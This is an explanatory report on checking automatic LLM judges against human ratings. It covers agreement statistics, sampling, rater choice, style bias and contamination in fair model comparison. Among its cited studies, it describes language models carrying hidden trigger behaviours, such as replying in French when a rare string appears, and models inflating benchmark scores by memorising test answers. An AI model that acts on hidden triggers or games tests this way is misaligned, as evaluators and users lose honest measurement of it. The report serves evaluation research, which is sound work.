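# Human evaluation as a check on automatic LLM judges, and its part in fair model comparison

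## What it means to check an automatic judge against human raters

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges to grade chat replies, summaries, explanations and most other free text, where a program cannot look up the right answer. Judges are cheap and fast, but they make mistakes, and their scores don't show how many. To check a judge, researchers ask people to rate a sample of the same outputs and compare their verdicts with the judge's. This is a kind of meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation method. In this report, "raters" are the people who rate the outputs, and "judge" on its own always means the model.

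Checking a judge against human raters differs from meta-judging, in which language models grade the verdicts of other language models. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this approach. A meta-judge may share the biases of the judge it grades, while human raters provide evidence from outside the models.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

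A fixed answer key is enough to grade a multiple-choice exam or a sum, but open-ended requests have no such key. One test question in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Thousands of different posts would be good answers. Before LLM judges, researchers scored such texts with BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference written by a person. But two good blog posts may share hardly any phrases. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that these formulas do badly on stories and instructional texts for this reason. Testing models only on questions with an answer key can also miss differences that matter to users. Zheng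 and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred models tuned for chat to the untuned originals, although the two scored almost the same on standard benchmarks such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

Gu and colleagues define a judge as a model that takes a text to evaluate and a context, and generates an evaluation. The context is usually a prompt that states the criteria, sometimes with the earlier conversation. The evaluation may be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence.

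Most judges work in one of three formats. Some score a single answer, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Some mark it pass or fail, which is the easiest format to analyse and the one most of the statistics below assume. Others read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, sometimes with ties allowed. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Pairwise choices pick up small differences that a score can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and sixty make 1,770.

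A judge may also get a worked solution to compare with the answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade answers from models to ten maths questions, each in two orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When it first solved the problem itself and then saw its solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve problems of this kind when asked directly, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. A model's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to its skill at grading that task, so its grading needs to be tested separately.

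### The human reference and the judge's two kinds of error

That test compares the judge with a set of human ratings, called the human reference. If several raters score each item, researchers usually merge their scores into one pooled label by taking the majority, the mean or the median. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct answer as one that humans judge to be correct, and assumes that raters either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. The error rates below depend on this strong assumption.

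The items that both the raters and the judge have labelled form a calibration set, which is used to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, with the human reference determining which answers are good or bad.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values that Lee and colleagues use for illustration. Let it grade 1,000 answers from a model whose true pass rate is 60%, so that raters would pass 600 of them and fail 400. The judge passes 540 of the 600 good answers. It also passes 120 of the 400 bad ones, because it catches only 70% of them. It therefore passes 660 answers in all and reports a pass rate of 66%. In general:

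reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With this judge's numbers, the formula for the reported rate reduces to 0.3 + 0.6 × true rate. A model with a true rate of 30% gets 48%, and a model with a true rate of 90% gets 84%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 75%, so the judge overrates models below that rate and underrates models above it. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of ten points is reported as six. The factor 0.6 is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance, which reports the same rate for every model.

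Grading more answers does not fix this error. With a million answers, the judge's score would be a very precise 66%, but the true figure would still be 60%. An analyst can use a calibration set to estimate the judge's two error rates, then work back from 66% to 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes that researchers routinely treat raw judge scores as measurements of model quality, with no correction and no confidence interval.

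### Agreement, with and without chance

Researchers who check a judge often report percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the raters give the same verdict. *GuessArena* (2025), which tests specialist knowledge and reasoning through a guessing game, is typical. Its developers had people label a sample of 1,200 items and found that the judge, GPT-4o, matched the labels 92.33% of the time. Several other models scored between 86% and 92%, which the developers took as evidence that the choice of judge matters little.

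How good is 92%? That depends on how often the raters said "pass". Suppose raters and a judge grade 100 answers with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pass | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Raters fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the raters agree on 84 + 4 = 88 of the 100 answers, so percent agreement is 88%. But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the raters 90% of the time.

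Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate but handed out passes at random. Here both pass 90% of answers. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

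A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The always-pass judge gets 0. The other judge gets 0.33 because, as the table shows, it caught only four of the ten bad answers.

Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but counts disagreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the table's 200, of which 180 are passes and 20 are fails, will differ. That chance is 18.1%. The observed disagreement is 12%, so alpha is 1 − 12/18.1, or 0.34. For two raters and pass-or-fail labels, the two measures give nearly the same value. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

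All of these figures depend on the answers as well as on the judge. The judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 agrees with raters on 82% of the answers from the 60% model, with a kappa of 0.62. On a model with a true rate of 90%, its agreement rises to 88% and its kappa falls to 0.47, although its error rates are the same. Agreement also doesn't measure whether errors raise or lower the overall pass rate. In the table, the judge failed six good answers and passed six bad ones, so its overall pass rate is exactly right. With the 60% model, it made 60 wrong fails and 120 wrong passes, which accounts for the six extra points. To work out how a judge affects a score, a reader needs its sensitivity and specificity, or the full table.

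### The result that made judges popular

LLM judges came into wide use in 2023, and the best-known evidence for them was their rate of agreement with human raters. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. The study also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with those votes 87% of the time.

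These figures leave out ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and the researchers counted a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie. With ties included, agreement on the first part of the MT-Bench questions drops to 66% between GPT-4 and the raters and 63% among the raters. Part of the drop occurs because a random guess is right half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, still leaves a drop, with 85% becoming 0.70 and 66% becoming 0.49. The 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. The excluded votes, more than a third of the total, were those in which GPT-4 or the rater found no clear winner.

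In both versions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater about as often as another human rater did. This was the stronger finding, and it justified much of the enthusiasm. It is weaker support for using judges to separate models of nearly equal quality, as people often do now. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a small model with no chat training, to GPT-4, and many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement was close to 100% for the most lopsided pairs and about 70% for the closest ones.

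The study also showed that human verdicts can change. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

### Fair comparison, contamination and dynamic evaluation

Most people read evaluation scores to compare models. A comparison is fair if models of equal quality get equal expected scores. An inaccurate judge can still meet this condition. If two models both have a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge has the same error rates on both, each gets 66%. The comparison can become unfair when the error rates differ between models, which Fiedler found can happen. If the judge's sensitivity is the same on both models' answers but its specificity is 0.7 on one's and 0.8 on the other's, the scores become 66% and 62%, a four-point gap between equally good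 models.

The questions can also make a comparison unfair if they or their answers were in a model's training data, which is the usual meaning of contamination. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact copies from versions that differ only in wording, such as the same programming task with an extra opening sentence. They count both as contamination but note that the second is debated, because it is hard to tell whether a model that solves a reworded problem is recalling the answer or reasoning.

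*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) starts with the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. It lists five ways a model can get an answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The training data may contain the test item, the document the item was based on, the later outcome of an event the item asks the model to predict, or so many items of the same pattern that the model can skip the reasoning. The model may also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Keeping the test secret prevents only the first of these. A private medical exam based on published case reports is contaminated from the day it is written if the reports are in the training data.

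Human raters do not correct for the advantage a model gains by memorizing test answers. Suppose two models would each pass 60% of unseen questions, but one has memorized good answers to a tenth of the test. It passes all of those and 60% of the rest, for a total of 64%. Raters who check its answers will confirm the 64%, because the memorized answers are good.

Dynamic evaluation addresses this problem by generating, altering or extending questions at test time, whereas a static benchmark uses one fixed set. Chen and colleagues describe two main forms: benchmarks that keep adding material newer than the models' training data, and benchmarks that create new versions of existing questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) contrasts this approach with private benchmarking, which keeps the questions hidden. Some researchers use "dynamic" more loosely. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*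 (2024) also applies it to evaluations where the questions are fixed and a language model does the grading. That definition would include MT-Bench, which is static in the stricter sense because its 80 questions do not change.

New questions do not stop a model from finding answers during the test, as Angulo and colleagues point out, and they do not make the judge more accurate. A judge that is lenient towards one model stays lenient when the questions change. The two methods should be used together because dynamic evaluation reduces the advantage of having seen the test, and human ratings show how the judge affects the scores.

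### The FreeEval proposal

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this pairing in *FreeEval*, which presents an open-source toolkit for testing language models. They wrote that human evaluation and contamination detection, along with dynamic evaluation, "enhance the fairness of the evaluation outcomes". They used "meta-evaluation" for any check on whether an evaluation is fair, reliable and valid, so the term included contamination detection. They called human evaluation the gold standard.

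The toolkit implemented these ideas as modules that a user could combine in a single configuration file. It offered four existing collections of human preferences for checking judges, including the one from MT-Bench, and an interface in which raters could create new ones by comparing two answers or scoring one. It also offered two statistical tests for contamination. Min-K% Prob uses the words in a test item to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities; if even those probabilities are fairly high, the text was probably in the model's training data. The other test uses the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, which can be compared with its loss on freshly generated questions of the same kind. Further modules tested whether a judge favoured answers in a certain position or of a certain length. For dynamic evaluation, the toolkit included KIEval, a method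 from the same research group in which one model generates follow-up questions for another. None of the six other toolkits that Yu and colleagues compared had all of these features.

The FreeEval experiments tested two other things, prompt format and running time. The same small Llama 2 model scored about 50% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with one prompt format and about 31% with another, which is a good reason to test all models under identical settings. On a single graphics processor, FreeEval finished HellaSwag in 0.36 hours, compared with 1.08 and 1.72 hours for two rival toolkits.

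No experiment tested the claim about fairness. A test could have trained a copy of a model on the test questions and checked whether the toolkit's modules removed the gap between the two models' scores. Another could have taken two models that raters considered equally good and checked whether the judge scored them equally, with and without the human check.

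## Choosing what people rate, who rates it and how

To test whether a judge scores two models fairly, researchers need human ratings of outputs from both. They have to decide which outputs people will see, which of the judge's verdicts to check, who the raters will be and what to ask them. A poor decision on any of these can make the judge look better or worse than it is.

### Which items to rate

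The simplest choice is a random sample. If raters label 300 answers drawn at random from 10,000, the judge's agreement and error rates on the sample are fair estimates of its rates on the whole set. But a random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If the judge marks 3% of answers as failures, the sample will include only about nine of them, which is too few to tell how often those verdicts are right.

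In a stratified sample, researchers divide the items into groups, called strata, and draw a set number from each. The strata may be models, kinds of question or the judge's verdicts. The sample no longer has the same mix of items as the full set, so the analyst has to weight each stratum by its size in the full set.

Take the judge from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which passed 660 of 1,000 answers and failed 340. Suppose raters label 50 of the passes and 50 of the fails. On average they will pass about 41 of the first group and 9 of the second. An analyst who simply counts these labels will get a sensitivity of 41/50 and a specificity of 41/50, or 82% for both, when the true values are 90% and 70%. The raters' pass rate will also look like 50%. Weighting brings back the right figure:

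human pass rate = 0.66 × 41/50 + 0.34 × 9/50 = 0.60

Because a judge's error rates can differ between models, every model in the comparison needs its own items in the sample.

### An audit of 1,000 responses

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) describes an audit that is a good model for this kind of sampling. The benchmark tests whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. It has 270 scenarios, each written in five framings. Four ask for the misconduct, more or less openly, and a benign one asks for honest help with the same problem. Sixteen models produced 21,600 responses, and the main judge, GPT-5.5, labelled each one as refusal or compliance.

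Three people then labelled 1,000 of the responses, 200 from each framing. The researchers balanced the sample across models, kinds of misconduct, scientific fields and the user's apparent intent. The raters worked independently, using the same rubric as the judge, and their majority label was the human reference. Three responses were failed generations, which left 997. The framings are equally common in the full set, so the overall figures need no weighting by framing.

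Any two raters agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.89. The judge agreed with the majority on 90.8%, with a kappa of 0.857. The results for each framing are much less even:

| Framing | All three raters agree | Judge agrees with majority | Judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 79.5% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
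| Most Covert | 94.0% | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.870 |

The judge and the raters disagreed on more than one in five responses to Covert prompts, so the benchmark's 45% refusal rate for those prompts is uncertain. Its main finding, that models fail to refuse 72% of Most Covert requests, is much better supported.

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the pattern. The researchers wrote the Most Overt and Covert prompts by hand, then had a language model create the Overt and Most Covert prompts by rewriting them as more direct requests for work. In one scenario, the Covert prompt is a question about how to write up an unfinished training run so that it doesn't weaken the paper's story, while the Most Covert prompt is a request for the missing last row of the results table. It is easier to tell whether a response contains that row than whether general writing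 advice amounts to helping with misconduct.

A second LLM judge would not have exposed the problem. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge, and on Covert prompts it agreed with GPT-5.5 on 92.4% of responses. The two judges agreed with the human raters on only 77% and 78%. Comparison with the human ratings suggests that the judges made many of the same mistakes, or at least applied the same threshold.

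The overall kappas are somewhat inflated. With two possible labels, 90.8% agreement cannot give a kappa above about 0.82. The reported 0.857 is possible because benign prompts have their own pair of labels, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". The prompt determines which pair applies, so nobody could confuse the two pairs, but the formula still counts this as agreement beyond chance. For the four misconduct framings alone, the judge agreed with the majority on 88.7% of responses, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.77. The kappa for agreement among the raters is inflated for the same reason.

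A sample of this size can reveal a type of prompt on which the judge does badly. With 200 responses per framing, the margin of error is about six points for Covert prompts and less than three for Most Covert ones, so the 19-point gap between them is real. Differences between models are harder to detect because each model has only about 62 responses in the sample. The judge's agreement rates on two models would have to differ by about ten points to stand out from chance, so the audit could easily miss a judge that favours one model by four points. Within a single framing, each model has only 12 or 13 responses, which is too few for any comparison.

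### Which verdict to check

Many published scores combine several judge decisions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compares two ways of getting a language model to describe its own hidden behaviour in plain words. One such behaviour is replying in French whenever a rare string appears in the prompt. The two methods are Introspection Adapters (IA), which already existed, and SAR, which the paper introduces.

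One LLM judge checked whether each self-report named the true behaviour. If a report didn't, a second judge picked out its main claim and graded how close that claim was to the truth. A specific but wrong claim counted as a hallucination. If the report was correct, a third judge checked whether it described the behaviour broadly or only repeated details from the training examples.

Kutsyk and Zieliński asked for ratings of the final label on each response instead of checking each of these steps separately. They argued that separate checks would not show whether their conclusions held, because most of the individual decisions could be right while the way they combine is wrong. A simple calculation supports them. If a label depends on three decisions, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three will be right only 86% of the time.

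The check changed several results. The judge classed 59% of IA's responses and 29% of SAR's as hallucinations, which meant that SAR, the new method, halved the rate. After correction with three volunteers' ratings, the figures were 51% and 40%. Kutsyk and Zieliński also found that people upheld only 36% of the reports that the judge had called broad. At that rate, SAR's largest count of broad reports would fall from 420 to about 150. In one setting, IA led SAR on broad reports by 37 to 13 according to the judge, but SAR led by about 11 to 4 after correction. On the more basic measure of how often each method named the hidden behaviour, the order stayed the same in six of seven settings.

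These corrections are rough. The researchers stratified by setting, method and verdict, and took at most seven responses from each stratum, for a total of 173 on the basic question, so a single response can move a stratum's estimate by 14 points. Two of the study's six raters were language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four were the first author and the three volunteers. Some of the pooled figures, including the reversal from 37–13, mix votes from people and models.

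The check also did not directly test the main published number, the hit rate, which counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses to it names the behaviour. If the judge wrongly credits 5% of bad responses and its errors are independent, a prompt with five bad responses has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of counting as a success. A judge that looks accurate on single responses can therefore inflate the hit rate substantially. To check the hit rate directly, raters would have to read all five responses to each prompt in a sample.

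### Who should rate, and how many people per item

The raters should be people whose judgement the score is meant to represent. Likely users should rate the helpfulness of a chat reply, though crowd workers may be good enough, and radiologists should rate a radiology report. Many research teams use themselves or their students as raters because they are available and know the task.

Authors may rate their own study's outputs differently from other people. On whether a report named the hidden behaviour, the judge's kappa was 0.61 with the first author and 0.31 with the majority of the volunteers. The author may have understood the task better, or may have read the criteria as the judge's prompt intends because they helped design the study. The two language models, which had no part in the design, agreed with the author at 0.64 to 0.66. This gives some support to the first explanation, though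 models may share a reading that most people would not. The volunteers also labelled only some of the items. Kutsyk and Zieliński reported the groups separately, so readers can see the gap, and other teams that rate their own outputs should do the same.

The right number of raters per item depends on how much the raters disagree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from noise and from some raters being stricter than others. An ICC of 1 means that all raters agreed on the score for every item.

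On a scale from 0 to 5, the mean score of all twelve students had an ICC of 0.957. A mean is always more reliable than one person's score. If r is the ICC of a single rater, then:

ICC of the mean of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Working backwards from 0.957 gives an average of 0.65 for a single rater, but the figure varies widely between tasks. It is 0.79 for STS-B, where people score how similar two sentences are in meaning, and 0.43 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The mean of three raters would reach about 0.92 on STS-B but only 0.69 on MT-Bench, where it would take about twelve raters to reach 0.90. Three raters per item is a common choice, but it is too few for some tasks. A small pilot with more raters shows whether three are enough. Adding raters averages out individual differences but cannot remove a mistake that they all make.

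### Blinding and instructions

Raters should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Some raters in the MT-Bench study were willing to change their choice after reading GPT-4's reasoning. If they had read it first, their agreement with GPT-4 would probably have been higher but less informative. Raters also should not know which model wrote an answer, since they may score it higher if the model is famous.

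Kutsyk and Zieliński hid from raters both the verdict and the method behind each response, and settled the protocol and written guidelines before rating began. Their raters saw the same material as the judge, which makes disagreements easier to interpret. If raters had a source document that the judge lacked, a disagreement could mean either that the judge reasoned badly or that it was missing information.

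The instructions should also let raters say that a question doesn't apply. When people rated self-reports as broad or narrow, they could also choose a third option for text that did not report the hidden behaviour at all. They chose it in 36% of their ratings, although the first judge had accepted all the responses as correct reports. Without it, they would have had to repeat the judge's mistake by calling those responses broad or narrow.

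### The scale

Researchers often pick a rating scale out of habit, but it can affect how well a judge agrees with people. Li and colleagues had each student score every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order. Six language models did the same. The ICC between the students' mean score and the models' mean score was highest on the 0–5 scale:

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
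|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

This ICC falls if the models score consistently higher or lower than people, whereas an ordinary correlation would ignore such a shift.

A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but the evidence for it is modest. Its lead over 0–100 is tiny for a sample of 150 items. It did best on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 did best on STS-B and 0–10 on MT-Bench, but each benchmark had only 25 items. A few of the students may account for some of the 0–10 scale's weakness. The six men's scores were less reliable on that scale than on 0–5 (ICC of 0.836 against 0.904), while the six women's hardly changed. The students could also give fractional scores on all three scales, so the study provides little evidence about the whole-number scales that most evaluations use.

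The same model often gave inconsistent scores when only the scale changed. On MT-Bench, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between a model's own scores on the three scales averaged 0.74, and was only 0.48 for the small Mistral 7B. Raters and the judge should therefore use the same scale, and scores from different scales are hard to compare.

Agreement was also much weaker on open-ended tasks than the overall figure of 0.853 suggests. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for STS-B but 0.517 for MT-Bench. Pooling the benchmarks raises the overall figure because it mixes items with very different typical scores, and a judge gets credit for telling them apart. For a developer who wants to grade chat replies, the MT-Bench result is more relevant than the overall figure.

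### When more than one rating is right

So far, we have assumed that each item has one correct label, which raters may miss through carelessness or lack of knowledge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study rating indeterminacy, where an item has more than one reasonable rating. For example, a joke may be toxic on one sensible reading and harmless on another. A single rater can find both readings reasonable, so indeterminacy is different from a dispute between raters who are each sure of their answer.

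Most studies use forced choice, where a rater has to pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every option the rater finds reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a rater can then answer "yes", "no" or both. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out four ways to pool the answers. Suppose ten people rate whether a reply is toxic. Two find only "yes" reasonable, three find only "no" reasonable, and five accept both but choose "no" if they have to pick one. The four pooled labels are:

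| What raters give | Pooling | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| One option | Single winner | No |
| One option | Shares | Yes 20%, no 80% |
| Response set | Single set | Yes and no |
| Response set | Shares accepting each option | Yes 70%, no 80% |

A company might want to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It should then block this one, since 70% accept "yes". Judge A always answers "no" and almost never rates "yes" as reasonable. Judge B accepts "yes" about as often as people do, but tends to pick it when forced to choose. A forced-choice check will score judge A higher because it matches the majority label, even though only judge B would block the reply.

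Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries, with nine commercial language models as judges. They selected the judge that scored best on each agreement measure, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

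In one example from the earlier version, selecting a judge by a forced-choice measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo for grading the fluency of summaries, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share that were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The judges differed widely in how they handled unclear cases. On this task, when a judge had picked the negative option, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

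The researchers partly simulated the human data. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so they didn't show which other options people would have accepted. The researchers assumed a range of values for how often raters would accept a second option, based on what they had measured in the judges, and calculated response sets from those values. They also assumed that all raters on a task resolve unclear cases in the same way. The 31% is therefore the worst case within a plausible range. Each project has to measure how often its own raters would accept a second option.

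Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, raters should give response sets, and the analyst should compare the shares of people and of judge runs that accept each option. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of answer for a small subset and use it to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 such pairs did almost as well as complete response sets. A team with only forced choices should compare the full spread of answers instead of the majority label. This worked nearly as well when raters who chose the negative option would seldom have accepted the positive one. Response sets take raters more thought, so they may cost more. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it does not cover scores on a continuous scale, such as the fractional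 ones in the study of scales.

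## When the human raters are wrong

The methods so far treat the pooled human label as the truth. But raters make mistakes too, and collecting more ratings per item removes only some of those mistakes.

### Random errors and shared errors

Some errors are random. One rater loses concentration or misreads a line, and the others probably don't. Suppose each rater is right about an ordinary answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three raters will then be right 90% of the time. Other errors are shared. If an answer contains a subtle flaw that four out of five people miss, each rater is right only 20% of the time, and a majority vote makes matters worse:

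| One rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 9 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |

Researchers can screen out careless raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tests whether people and models can tell a singular "they" from a plural one, discarded 23 of 41 crowd workers for inattention or poor work. But neither screening raters nor measuring how well they agree reveals when careful raters agree on the wrong answer.

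*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels were internally consistent. For coherence, the mean score had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers, where 1 is perfect. Yet the two panels' means hardly correlated (0.01 to 0.07). An LLM judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers.

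A bigger crowd panel would only have given a more precise measurement of something that had little to do with the systems. Which system wrote a summary explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowd scores varied with the news article instead. Anyone who plans to compare models with a set of ratings can first calculate how much of the variation the choice of model explains. If that share is near zero, the ratings can't be used to rank the models, however reliable they look. A high share doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because a bias shared by the raters towards one model's style would also raise it.

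### Length, formatting and confidence

Raters often reward the way an answer is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness affected how many factual errors people noticed. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved the language models' evaluations but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations.

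LLM judges and human raters have similar preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. A judge may therefore agree with human raters because both favor long, confident answers, which raises the agreement rate without making the judge more accurate.

If a score is meant to show which answers users like, their taste for tidy headings is part of what it measures. That taste becomes an error when people read the score as a measure of correctness or reasoning.

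Statistical style control tries to separate the two. Chatbot Arena, now Arena, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and assumes that

probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style. For length alone, the formula becomes

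probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × d)

where d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. The regression estimates γ, the pull of length, together with all the strengths. Suppose two models are equally strong, one writes 600 words where the other writes 300, and γ is 0.9. Then d is 1/3 and the longer answer wins 57% of votes. The ordinary formula would credit this to the model's strength, while the new one credits it to length.

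Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also controlled for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later added controls for emoji and tone. Replies with a very positive tone had won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones.

Style control is limited by its reliance on votes on whatever the models happened to write. An answer that sets out its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so the correction can take away credit that the model earned. Style also has different effects in different tasks, which is why Arena's search ranking stopped using style control by default in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A cleaner test would show raters the same content in two styles, chosen at random.

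The same correction works on LLM judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also favor longer answers, so the judge's preference for length was probably even stronger than theirs. To check this for another judge, an analyst can fit the formula separately to the raters' and the judge's choices on the same pairs, then compare the two values of γ.

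### Expectations about a model

Most people have heard something about a model before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects their ratings. The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person used one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. An introductory page described the model's abilities, but for two-thirds of the participants it described a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms.

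Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one (the "oversold" group) rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while the "undersold" group rated it at 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. On a scale of usefulness and ease of use, the oversold group gave it 4.21 out of 5 and the undersold group gave it 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it.

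GPT-5 scored the participants' finished work. Its scores rose with the model's real strength, by 0.44 standard deviations per tier, but had no clear link with the description (0.14, p = 0.28). The researchers then looked at how each person's opinion of the model had changed. They give two coefficients for each predictor, one for usefulness and one for intelligence, in standard deviations:

| Predictor of the change in opinion | Usefulness | Intelligence |
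|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

There is good evidence that a false description shifts first impressions, because people given the same model read different descriptions. The claim that ratings reflect expectations more than performance is less well supported. The table shows changes in opinion, not final ratings, and people who have just reported that a model beat their expectations will naturally rate it higher than before. Errors in GPT-5's scores would also weaken any measured link between opinion and quality.

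Morabito and colleagues checked those scores against people. For each task, three members of their lab rated 54 pieces of work without knowing the model, the description or GPT-5's score. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.298, and the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the mean of the three raters' scores was 0.301. The researchers concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But a fourth rater like these would have had a correlation of about 0.41 with the same mean.

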